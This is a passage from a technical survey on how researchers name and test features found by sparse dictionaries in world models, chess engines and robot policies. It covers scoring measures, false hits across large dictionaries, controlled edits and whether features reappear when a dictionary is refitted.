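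These features describe the video that the encoder receives. The study did not examine the predictor, which makes V-JEPA a world model. Researchers who edited the predictor's features would need a probe to tell whether a predicted hand had moved, because V-JEPA has no component that turns predictions into images (*Probing the Latent World*, 2026). The choice of layer also matters. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), probes could read the direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the networks onward.

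#### A vocabulary of image pieces

IRIS, introduced in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), converts each game frame into discrete tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next ones. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) examined versions with 16 tokens per frame, from a set of 512. Probes estimated the ball's horizontal position in Breakout from the activations, explaining 85% of its variance. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction changed the predicted tokens, and larger shifts changed them more. But larger shifts in almost any direction would probably do the same, and Zhang did not report whether the predicted ball moved.

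Researchers could fit a dictionary to the transformer's layers in the usual way. They could then project a feature onto the 512 tokens, much as they would onto a language model's vocabulary, to see which pieces of image it makes more likely. Editing the tokens' own representations would be harder. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) found that small edits had almost no effect in a similar autoencoder, which replaces each edited value with the nearest entry in its fixed set.

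#### Discrete variables and a recurrent state

Dreamer divides its state into two parts:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), with z_t drawn at random from probabilities that depend on h_t

Here, a is the action. The recurrent part of the state, h, carries information forward, and the random part, z, allows for several possible futures. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), which introduced this design, explains that a purely random state has trouble retaining information over many steps.

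In recent versions, z consists of discrete variables. With 32 variables of 32 options each, exactly 32 of its 1,024 numbers are 1 and the rest are 0. This code is already sparse, so researchers could start by checking when each option is chosen, as they did with Sokoban's channels. A dictionary might still find meaningful combinations of options. Scaling a feature up by half would produce a state that never occurs, so an edit has to switch an option or change the probabilities before the model samples from them.

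The recurrent part of the state, h, is an ordinary list of numbers and suits a sparse autoencoder better than z does. The effects of an edit also persist in h. Yao and colleagues changed the probabilities for z in DreamerV3 at one step, then restored either z or h at the next step. Restoring z left most of the later effect in place, while restoring h removed it.

This feedback changes how steering works. If h keeps 90% of a change from one step to the next, adding 1 unit at every step builds up to 10 units. A feature's apparent strength would therefore depend on whether researchers edit h once or at every step. Reconstruction errors would build up in the same way. The dictionary would also need training data from imagined rollouts, because DreamerV3 trains its policy entirely on those (*Hieros*, 2023). The original and edited predictions would need the same random draws, as in Yao and colleagues'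 experiments, because otherwise they could differ by chance alone.

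## How is a feature named when there is no vocabulary?

Researchers name an agent's features in five main ways. These methods differ in what people must supply beforehand and in the kinds of naming errors they tend to produce.

| Method | What people supply | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing the strongest examples | A judgement of what the examples share | A pattern that comes from the recordings, or fits only the strongest cases |
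| Sorting features into groups | The groups, and often some labelled features | Treating the group's name as the meaning of each feature |
| Writing a rule and scoring it | A concept and a program that detects it | A name that is too broad or too narrow |
| Matching to simulator variables or recorded events | A list of concepts or events | The nearest entry on the list when the right one is missing |
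| Asking a language or vision model | Examples and a prompt | A fluent description of surface details |

### Viewing the strongest examples

Many studies of agents start by viewing examples, because this requires no list of concepts and no program. The method can mislead, because people find shared patterns very easily.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured how easily people find a pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron or direction. They took 25 neurons of the language model BERT and 33 random directions in the same layer, and collected the ten sentences that most activated each. They mixed these with sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in every set without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and only 14%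 of the sets of random sentences.

There is no particular reason to expect BERT to use a random direction, yet the sentences farthest along one can still share a convincing pattern. Such a pattern is therefore poor evidence that a direction means anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, which makes the ten sentences farthest along almost any direction resemble one another.

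The patterns also changed with the data. Among questions from Quora, one neuron seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, the sentences that activated it most strongly began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Recordings of an agent may be even more misleading, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a feature's ten strongest frames come from two runs, they will share a level, a position and a moment as well as whatever the feature detects. Taking at most one frame per run reduces this problem. Viewers can also repeat the naming on other recordings, such as an engine's games against itself as well as human games. They can try to name random directions too, to see how many names they would have found anyway.

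### Sorting features into groups

Sorting features automatically saves people from viewing thousands of them. Swann and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier that uses activation statistics to separate general robot features from memorised ones.

Grouping features by their activation statistics sorts them by kind but doesn't identify what each one represents. Suppose one feature is active briefly whenever a gripper closes on an object, and another whenever it lets go. In a task with one grasp and one release, both are active once in every run, for equally long, so their statistics don't distinguish them even though they mark opposite events. Someone still has to name each feature by another method.

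### Two rival names for one feature

Naming a feature with a written rule involves less guesswork, because a program can check the rule on every example, including those where the feature is weak or inactive. Lin and colleagues did this for 21 features of the chess engine BT4. The difficulty is choosing between rules that all partly fit.

A hypothetical feature is active on 1,000 of 500,000 squares. A researcher thinks it marks forks, and writes a rule for squares holding a piece that attacks two enemy pieces at once. A colleague thinks it marks squares next to the enemy king. The table adds two deliberately bad names for comparison. The base rate is the share of all squares that fit a name.

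| Name | Squares where it holds | Active squares that fit | Precision | Recall | Precision ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 10,000 | 700 | 70% | 7% | 35 |
| Next to the enemy king | 60,000 | 950 | 95% | 1.6% | 7.9 |
| Any square | 500,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Knight fork on f7 | 100 | 60 | 6% | 60% | 300 |

Precision favours broad names, because a name that holds almost everywhere will also hold where the feature is active. "Next to the enemy king" has higher precision than "fork", and "any square" has higher precision than both. Dividing precision by the name's base rate corrects for this, and "fork" then scores much higher than "next to the enemy king". But the ratio favours narrow names, because even a few hits produce a high score when the base rate is tiny. The best-scoring name is now "knight fork on f7", which leaves 94% of the feature's activity unexplained.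 Recall also favours narrow names.

It is more useful to count the squares on which the two serious names disagree:

| Kind of square | Number | Feature active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, next to the enemy king | 2,000 | 680 | 34% |
| Fork, elsewhere | 8,000 | 20 | 0.25% |
| No fork, next to the enemy king | 58,000 | 270 | 0.47% |
| Neither | 432,000 | 30 | 0.007% |

The feature is rarely active when only one of the two names applies, so both researchers were partly right. "Fork next to the enemy king" has a precision of 68% and a recall of 34%. Its F1 score is 0.45, compared with 0.13 for "fork" and 0.03 for the name about the king. Comparing the original two names on a single measure would not have revealed this combined name.

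#### Which scores can separate a good name from a bad one?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that the problem is general. In their example, a neuron is active on pictures of pets. All of these pictures also show an animal, so precision can't separate "pet" from "animal". The neuron is active on every picture of a dog, so recall can't separate "pet" from "dog". (Their paper uses the two terms the other way round.) They also point out that showing people a neuron's strongest examples and asking whether a name fits measures only precision.

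They then tested 18 scores by damaging correct labels. One test deleted half of a concept's labels at random, and the other added random labels until there were twice as many. A useful score should get worse in both tests. Only five did: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the intersection over union of labels and activity.

AUROC, the chance that a feature is stronger on a random example with the concept than on one without it, is a poor test for naming features after rare concepts, because it can be high even when the feature is mostly active where the concept is absent. Suppose a concept holds in 0.1% of positions, and a feature is equally active in all of these and in 1% of the others. The AUROC is about 0.995, but only 9% of the feature's activity occurs in positions with the concept. *Playing Dumb* used AUROC to compare its dictionaries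 for the chess network Maia-2. AUROC may be good enough for ranking dictionaries, but a high value would not justify naming a feature after a rare concept.

Precision and recall also depend on how researchers fit the dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (2024) looked for features in language models that detect a word's first letter. Dictionaries with few features active at once gave high precision and low recall, and dictionaries with many gave the reverse. A chess feature's recall of 7% may therefore reflect the sparsity setting as much as the network's concepts.

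### Matching features to a simulator's records

A simulator tracks where every object is and what the robot is touching, so it can label thousands of frames automatically, though people still decide which facts to record. Jin and colleagues match features to events in the arm's movement instead, and use a vision-language model only to describe the events afterwards.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* uses the strictest matching procedure so far. A feature must match a concept with at least 90% precision and 5% recall, and be active at least 50 times. The paper tries four cut-offs for what counts as active, from zero to 30% of the feature's maximum. If several concepts qualify, the feature takes the name of the one with the highest recall. In the repeat check on new runs, the feature's activity must come from at least five runs, with no more than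 half from any one.

These rules guard against names that are too narrow or too broad. The precision requirement excludes narrow concepts that miss most of the feature's activity, and choosing by recall tends to select the narrowest concept that remains. They also leave many features unnamed. In the chess example, "fork" would fail on precision and "next to the enemy king" would fail on recall. Even the combined name would fail at 68%, unless a higher cut-off removed the activations that don't fit.

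#### Names for random directions

The researchers applied the same procedure to shuffled labels and random directions. Shuffled labels produced no names. Shuffling leaves each concept as common as before, so frequency alone can't explain the names.

For the robot policy π0.5 in simulation, the names given to random directions covered 8 to 11 concepts per task, compared with 42 to 53 for dictionary features. A separate count on a real robot covered concepts that apply to all parts of a movement at once, such as an open hand. In π0.5's action expert, 3,231 random directions received names for 21 such concepts, while 61 dictionary features received names for 22.

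The likely reason is that a single direction accounts for 34% of the variance in that layer and predicts the command to the hand perfectly. Most random directions overlap with it a little, so they carry some of the same signal. A name that still holds on new runs therefore correctly describes when a direction is active, but it isn't always evidence that the dictionary has found a meaningful unit. The dictionary's advantage is clearer for concepts that the policy represents at one position, such as its next action at the last word of the instruction. On the real robot, no random direction received a name for any of these concepts.

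Names can also change when researchers refit the dictionary. For the policy OpenVLA, two dictionaries trained from different random starts shared 81–83% of their named features, but only 73% of the shared features had the same name in both.

### Scoring a whole dictionary against known board properties

Naming features one at a time doesn't show whether the dictionary as a whole is good. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses board games because a program can list many facts that a good dictionary should contain. Its networks are small language models trained to predict the next move in written records of chess or Othello games. They are not reinforcement-learning agents and are never given the board state, but probes can read it from their activations almost perfectly.

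For chess, the basic list has 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. A second list covers tactics and rules, including forks, pins and the right to castle. The researchers trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game and gave each one two scores.

The coverage score looks for one good feature per property:

coverage = average over properties of (the best F1 score that any single feature achieves)

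For each feature, they try cut-offs from zero to 90% of its maximum and keep the best.

Board reconstruction combines features to predict the board. On 1,000 games, the researchers find every feature that detects some property with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property holds whenever any of its detectors is active, and compare the predicted board with the real one.

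Suppose, for example, that a feature is active only when White has a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3. Its precision for "white pawn on e4" is perfect, but if it is active in only 200 of the 1,000 positions with that pawn, its recall is 20% and its F1 score is 0.33. It therefore scores poorly on coverage as a detector of that pawn. Board reconstruction can still place the pawn correctly every time if other features respond to the remaining 800 positions.

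| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Dictionary, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best scores for the positions of pieces. The low scores for the random network show that the dictionaries mostly describe something the trained network learned. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many features stand for combinations of pieces, as in the example. The dictionaries still lose information that the probes can find, especially in chess.

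The scores for the second list are harder to interpret:

| Property | Linear probe | Coverage, trained network | Coverage, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

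A dictionary for the random network scores almost as well on queens and bishop pairs as one for the trained network. Karvonen and colleagues explain that these properties correlate with the move number, since players lose pieces as a game goes on. Common properties are also easy to match by chance. If a property holds in a share p of positions, a feature that is always active has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p). If a check is available in 35% of positions, such a feature would score 0.52, the same as the random network.

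Even the perfect score for being in check may be less impressive than it looks, because the game records mark a check with a plus sign and a feature could reach this score by keeping track of that symbol. The trained network's dictionary and the probes both do worse on forks and pins than on any other property in the table. The network may not represent these tactics in a way that a single direction can capture, in which case the dictionary's low scores would not be due to a flaw in the dictionary.

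The researchers' basic list ignores pieces still on their starting squares, because counting them inflates the reconstruction score. When they included these pieces, the score of a dictionary for the network's first layer rose from 0.01 to 0.52, although that layer contains very little information about the board. Early in a game, most pieces haven't moved, so knowing how far the game has gone is enough to guess where they are.

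A later study of an Othello network, *From States to Dynamics* (2026), still labels features in much the same way, requiring 95% precision on at least ten positions. Ten is a low minimum because a feature could meet it by chance. If a property holds in half of all positions, a feature active on ten unrelated positions has only about a one in 1,000 chance of matching it on all ten, but each feature is compared with more than a hundred properties, and a dictionary has thousands of features.

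### Agents that infer a hidden rule

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* applies this kind of scoring to an agent that reinforcement learning helped to train. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent sees nine objects and places them one by one into four buckets. The game accepts or rejects each placement according to a rule that the agent never sees. In this experiment there were two possible rules:

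| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The two rules require different placements for every shape, so a single placement reveals which rule applies. The agent often tries the placement that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the game rejects it. The researchers therefore know roughly what the agent has to keep track of.

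They scored the dictionary against eight concepts, the four shapes and four buckets that the agent can choose. For each concept, they took every feature with a precision of at least 80% and counted the concept as detected whenever any of these features was active. Over 10,000 decisions that they had set aside, they got these averages:

| Concepts | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
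| Shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.892 | 0.617 |

A group of features can have a precision of 51% even if each feature has a precision of at least 80%, because the features can overlap where they are right and differ where they are wrong. Suppose three features are each active on 100 decisions and right on 80 of them. If they are right on the same 80 decisions but wrong on different ones, the group is active on 140 decisions and right on 80, or 57%. Adding a feature to the group cannot lower its recall, but it can add new errors.

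The perfect recall for buckets is thus less informative than it looks. If the agent uses each bucket for a quarter of its decisions, a group with these scores is active on about half of all decisions, including nearly all those that use its bucket. When the group is active, the agent therefore chooses that bucket only about half the time.

Individual features were more specific. The researchers described each one from the 64 decisions on which it was most active. One was active when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle into bucket 1, which succeeded about half the time. This placement is right only under rule 2, so the feature is consistent with a first guess at the rule. Neither "circle" nor "bucket 1" would adequately name that guess, and the list of eight concepts has no entry for it. Another feature was active when the agent put a square into bucket 2, which always succeeded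 in those examples.

### Known concepts set the limit

All these scores go up when a dictionary's features match concepts the researchers already had in mind, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own scores. Their coverage score, for example, uses only the best feature for each property, so the score for piece positions can depend on at most 768 features, while their larger dictionaries have 8,192. The remaining features, more than 90% of the total, could represent new concepts or nothing at all without changing the score.

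The problem gets worse when researchers use such scores to choose a dictionary, as they did for Maia-2. A dictionary with features for plans that players have never named would score lower than one with a feature for every piece on every square, and researchers would then report that the network represents the game in terms of pieces and squares. Karvonen and colleagues used their scores to compare training methods and dictionary sizes, so this bias can also influence how others build dictionaries.

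The evaluation is even more circular in the Game of Hidden Rules. Its shapes and buckets describe the action that the agent chose, and the training objective already trains the dictionary to predict the agent's action scores. Retraining the dictionary without that part of the objective and repeating the evaluation would show how much it contributed.

The scores are still useful for finding bad dictionaries. If a probe can read the whole board from a layer but the features in that layer's dictionary don't indicate where the pieces are, the dictionary has lost information. But we learn little from a high score about the features that match nothing on the list.

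### Letting a language model write the rules

A language model can propose names without a fixed list and write each one as a program that a computer then checks. Press and Golubev do this with BinProp, a method for explaining why a chess engine prefers one move to another. Each concept, which they call a motif, is a short Python function that takes a position and returns true or false.

BinProp first builds a general collection of motifs using 100,000 winning positions, in which the player to move is clearly ahead, and 100,000 losing positions, in which that player is clearly behind. In each of 100 rounds, a language model proposes a motif, and a program measures how much more often it holds in winning positions than in losing ones. "Ahead in material", for example, holds in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if this gap exceeds one percentage point.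 If more than 70% of the winning positions where the new motif holds also fit an existing motif, the new one replaces the existing one only if its gap is larger. BinProp gives the results to the model before the next round.

To explain a particular move, BinProp looks for motifs that hold after the move but not after a weaker alternative. It ranks them by the product of two scores, one for how well the motif separates the two sets of positions and one for how useful it is in general.

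#### A test with near misses

The evaluation covers 100 positions from master games. For each one, the chess engine Stockfish generated three kinds of later position:

- positives, in which the player made the best move and kept the advantage
- negatives, in which the player made the weaker move
- nearby negatives, in which the player began with the best move but lost the advantage through a later mistake

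Press and Golubev give the language model four positive and four negative positions, but no nearby negatives. They then run its motifs on eight unseen positions of each of the three kinds. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any one kind.

The nearby negatives rule out motifs that rely on accidental details. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" perfectly separated the positives from the other negatives. But it was also true in the nearby negatives, which had the same early moves but no advantage, so it could not explain the difference.

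Strong language models mostly produced motifs of this kind when asked directly for general chess concepts. One motif from Anthropic's Fable 5 checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. Fable 5 scored an average of 0.031 with direct prompting and 0.296 with BinProp, the best result of the eight models tested. The researchers also tried an earlier method that uses probes on the chess engine Leela's activations to choose concepts, then uses those concepts to guide a written commentary. With Fable 5 as the language model, this method scored 0.051 after conversion into the same kind of program.

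The improvement is large, but 0.296 is still below the average of about 0.35 that a program would get by answering true or false at random for each position. Real motifs can do worse than chance because similar boards tend to get the same answer. A motif that is true for all eight nearby negatives scores zero, however well it does elsewhere, while random answers rarely get all eight wrong.

There is still some evidence that the score measures something useful. Simple position evaluators built from sets of ten motifs agreed more often with Stockfish about which continuation was better when the sets had higher scores (a correlation of 0.66). The evidence from people is weaker. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from BinProp and direct prompting, and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes an even split.

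#### Could this test name a feature?

BinProp explains differences between positions without looking at any network's activations. Press and Golubev say their score does not measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning. Stockfish may prefer a move for reasons unrelated to the motif.

The test could be adapted to features, though. Researchers would give the language model positions where a feature is active and positions where it is inactive, instead of winning and losing positions, and the model would write a program that predicts whether the feature is active. They would then score the program on new positions. To find inactive positions that closely resemble active ones, they could take an active position and move one piece at a time until the feature switched off. If the program still returned true, the name would be too broad or would refer to the wrong detail.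 For a robot policy, the program could read object positions and contacts from the simulator.

This would address two weaknesses of the other methods. The language model would not be restricted to a list written in advance, and the near misses would expose names that only describe what the strongest examples happen to share. The names would still depend on human concepts, because a language model learns its chess vocabulary from people, but it could combine familiar ideas to describe a condition that has no accepted name.

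Some parts of BinProp would have to change. Its general collection favours motifs that are more common in winning positions, but a feature may represent something that is equally common on both sides, such as a blocked pawn. The scoring would also need to reflect how rare features are, because BinProp tests equal numbers of each kind of position, which can make a poor name look good. Suppose a program returns true on 90% of the squares where a feature is active and on 5% of the others. In a balanced test, it would be right more than 92% of the time. But if the feature is active on only 0.2% of all squares, it would be inactive on 96.5% of the squares where the program returns true.

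The number of features is another obstacle. BT4's dictionary has almost half a million, and a separate search with 100 proposals for each would require about 49 million calls to a language model. Researchers could instead write a few hundred motifs as programs, which take little compute to run, and test them all against every feature. That would bring back a fixed list and its bias towards known concepts, so it would make sense to use the language model for influential features that no motif on the list can predict.

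## How can a feature's name be tested?

Suppose researchers name a feature of a robot policy "about to grasp". The name could mean any of four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The feature is active only when the robot is about to grasp | Precision on recordings that played no part in choosing the name |
| It is active whenever the robot is about to grasp | Recall on recordings, and sensitivity on newly made cases |
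| The policy uses it to grasp | Removing or scaling the feature, compared with other edits of the same size |
| Another dictionary would contain it | Refitting the dictionary from different random starts |

In *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Judea Pearl's scale of causal questions to distinguish such claims. Even high precision and recall show only an association. An ablation is an intervention, so it can show that changing a feature changes behaviour under the conditions tested, but not that the feature is the network's only mechanism for that behaviour.

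### Precision on new recordings

A feature's precision usually drops on new data, because choosing features with high scores also picks some that scored high by chance. If a feature's true precision is 70%, it has about a 3.5% chance of fitting its name on at least 18 of 20 activations, a measured precision of 90% or more. Among 1,000 such features, about 35 would reach that score, but they would average about 70% on new recordings. If each feature were tested on 200 activations, practically none would reach 90%.

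The new recordings should be whole runs, because assigning frames at random would put near copies of the same moment on both sides of the split. Ideally, the dictionary should also be fitted without the test runs. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* fitted its dictionary to all 500 runs, including those held out to test its classifiers. The fitting used no information about which runs failed, so it could not leak the test labels, but the features may describe those runs better than they would describe new ones.

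### Sixteen false hits

The size of a dictionary makes luck a bigger problem. Suppose a test is strict enough that a meaningless feature passes only once in 1,000 times. If researchers apply it to all 16,384 features of a dictionary, they should expect about 16 false hits:

16,384 × 1/1,000 ≈ 16.4

If 40 features pass, roughly 16 of them may be unrelated to the concept. Testing every feature against 100 concepts would produce about 1,600 false matches.

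The simplest remedy is to choose features on one set of runs and confirm them on another. If an equally strict test is applied to the 16 false hits on independent data, only 16 × 1/1,000, or 0.016, are expected to pass again. But a second test does not remove errors caused by features of the environment that stay the same in every run. If a feature responds to the corner of a fixed maze, the name "power-up" will pass in every new game because the power-up is always in that corner.

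When recordings are too scarce to split, researchers can make the test stricter. Requiring odds of 1 in about 328,000 for each feature would keep the chance of even one false hit below 5%, but it would also reject many real matches. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less severe. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used it when comparing groups of neurons with random groups. It ranks the features by p-value, the probability of a score at least as good arising by chance, and finds the last rank j for which:

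p_j ≤ j × α / m

Here m is the number of features tested and α is the acceptable share of false hits. With 16,384 features and α at 5%, the 40th-smallest p-value must be at most 1 in 8,192 for 40 features to be accepted. The procedure assumes independent tests, which is doubtful for a TopK dictionary because its features compete for the same K places.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. According to *Go Figure* (2025), many readers misunderstood the study because its only figure showed the results before correction for multiple comparisons, not after. A dictionary study can avoid similar confusion by reporting how many features it searched, how many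 passed the first test and how many passed a second.

Researchers also choose among layers. In DriveWAM, one of the driving networks Tao and colleagues studied, classifiers using the ordinary autoencoder could tell red from green traffic lights with 80% balanced accuracy in layer 15, but only 54% and 56% in the other two layers. Reporting only layer 15 would give too favourable a picture of the whole network. However, layer 15 also did best in SimWAM, at 80% against 61% and 52%, so its advantage is unlikely to be luck.

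### Sensitivity on newly made cases

A "fork" feature with low recall, which misses most forks, may have the wrong name, or it may have the right name but respond unreliably. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a way to separate these problems in language models by testing a feature without using its name.

Researchers collected 15 passages that activated a feature and gave them to a language model, which wrote ten new passages of the same kind without seeing any description of the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. To check that the new passages were fair tests, people compared them with the originals without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

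Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 were active on no more than half of their new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000. These figures probably overstate the sensitivity of the largest dictionaries, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of those dictionaries' features, which were either too rare or inactive on shortened passages.

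The same test would work for an agent. To test a chess feature named for forks, a program could take positions where the feature is active, move the fork to other squares, change the uninvolved pieces, and ask players whether the new positions show the same pattern. The feature's sensitivity would be the share of these new positions that activate it. This would be especially useful for BT4's dictionary of almost half a million features, where nearly half of the named examples had a recall below 50%.

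### Changing one thing in a scene

Some names remain indistinguishable however many recordings there are. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers can't test whether two properties vary independently unless they observe cases where one changes without the other. In Ms. Pacman's fixed maze, that rules out separating the power-up from its corner by watching more games. A simulator can create the missing cases:

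| Scene | If the feature represents the power-up | If it represents the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Player beside the power-up in its usual corner | Active | Active |
| Player beside a power-up placed elsewhere | Active | Inactive |
| Player in the corner, power-up removed | Inactive | Active |

Ordinary games contain many scenes like the one in the top row, but these scenes don't show which name is right. One scene of each of the other kinds is more informative than thousands like the top row's, though researchers should repeat the test with several players' positions and several new places for the power-up.

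It isn't always possible to change only one thing. Removing a chess pawn also opens lines for other pieces and changes the material balance. Moving a cup in a robot's view uncovers whatever was behind it. A control edit can help, such as removing a different pawn or moving another object the same distance. The altered scene should be one the agent could plausibly encounter, or its response may reveal more about how it handles strange inputs than about the feature.

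A simulator also lets researchers save a state, run the agent from it, then restore the state and the random draws and run it again with the feature changed. They can then test whether a robot that dropped a cup would still have dropped it if the feature had been weaker, which is hard to do outside a simulator.

### Does the network use the feature?

Editing a feature may change an agent's behaviour because of the edit's size rather than the feature's meaning. Removing a feature with strength f and a direction of length 1 moves the activation by a distance f. A fair control moves the activation the same distance in another direction, on the same inputs. Removing random features, as was done with Maia-2, is a weaker control because many of them are inactive, and removing those doesn't move the activation.

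Random directions can also be too easy a comparison. Suppose a layer has 1,000 numbers but its activations vary in only 100 dimensions. On average, only a tenth of a random direction's squared length lies in those 100 dimensions, and later layers may ignore the rest. A harder control uses directions along which the activations normally vary. When Jin and colleagues used this control in π0.5, the difference between their selected feature and the control nearly disappeared.

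A feature's name should also predict which behaviours stay the same when the feature is removed. In CoinRun, blinding the agent to buzzsaws made it run into them but hardly affected its other failures. A general loss of ability would not explain this pattern. If an ablation has no effect, the network may still use the feature, because another part of the network can carry the same information.

It also helps to choose features by one measure and test them by another, as Jin and colleagues did with event scores and ablations. They found that the same few features in OpenVLA scored highly across events, so ten matches between features and events may be only two or three separate findings.

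### Edits outside the normal range

Large edits can push a network into states it never enters by itself. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(a − 5), where a is a feature's strength and normally lies between 0 and 4. The unit normally outputs zero, so the feature doesn't affect the agent through it. If researchers raise the strength to 20, the output jumps to 15 and the agent's behaviour may change sharply. This only shows how the network responds to a strength that never occurs in normal operation. Most of the successful edits to the Heist agent's channels and features used values outside the normal range.

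Setting a feature to zero can be unnatural if the feature is almost always active, so its average strength is a better replacement. Two values that are normal on their own can also be abnormal together, such as when the features for an open gripper and a closed gripper are both strong.

Researchers can keep a feature's strength within its normal range by copying it from a real scene in which the named property differs. If they scale the feature instead, they can try several small steps and report where each lies in that range. An effect that grows steadily from small edits is better evidence for the name than one that appears only at five times the highest recorded strength.

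### Would another dictionary contain it?

Fitting a dictionary starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched each feature in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in another and counted it as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the language model Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, two dictionaries shared 42%, and after nine refits about 35% of the features still appeared in only one dictionary. Some of these had clear, accurate descriptions, so a feature that is easy to name may not reappear when the dictionary is refitted.

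In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 96 TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% reappeared in no more than 5% of them. These shares are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

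The 10% of features that rarely reappeared mattered little. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing reliable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate for their lower activity. More training reduced their share to about 8% but no further.

Such features are not necessarily noise, however. Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they occupy much the same region of the activation space in every dictionary. Similarly, two people can describe every point on a flat surface exactly with different pairs of axes, and neither pair is the true one. In a test with artificial data, 20 true features shared a two-dimensional plane and the other 80 did not. The dictionaries reliably recovered the 80, but split up the plane differently each time. A robot's horizontal position could plausibly behave like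 this, in which case it would be worth naming the whole region rather than any single feature in it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) responds to the pessimistic reading of such results by reporting a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language models when researchers choose the design and training carefully. The measure pairs up the features of two dictionaries and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs, so 0.80 does not mean that 80% of features are shared. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.38.

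The studies also disagree about which design is most consistent. On small artificial data, Song and colleagues found that TopK recovered the true features far better than an ordinary autoencoder with a sparsity penalty (0.97 against 0.63). On real language models, Paulo and Belrose found the ordinary design more stable, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In GPT-2, only 0.3% of the ordinary design's features rarely reappeared, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. These results don't show which design would suit a chess engine or a robot policy, so researchers have to refit their own dictionaries. The few published comparisons in robot policies range from almost no overlap among Jin and colleagues' top five features to more than 80% overlap among features that had passed a strict naming test.

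### Features from untrained networks

A convincing name might also describe the network's input rather than anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by fitting dictionaries to language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model named 100 features from each dictionary, and the researchers scored how well the names predicted the features' activity. In the larger models, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave each word in a trained network a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

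Random weights scramble the input but leave much of its structure intact, so a dictionary can still learn a feature for a particular word. The random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few words, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are, as well as comparing them with features from random networks.

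Stability distinguished the trained model from the random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their refits on a random GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although many features still received good names.

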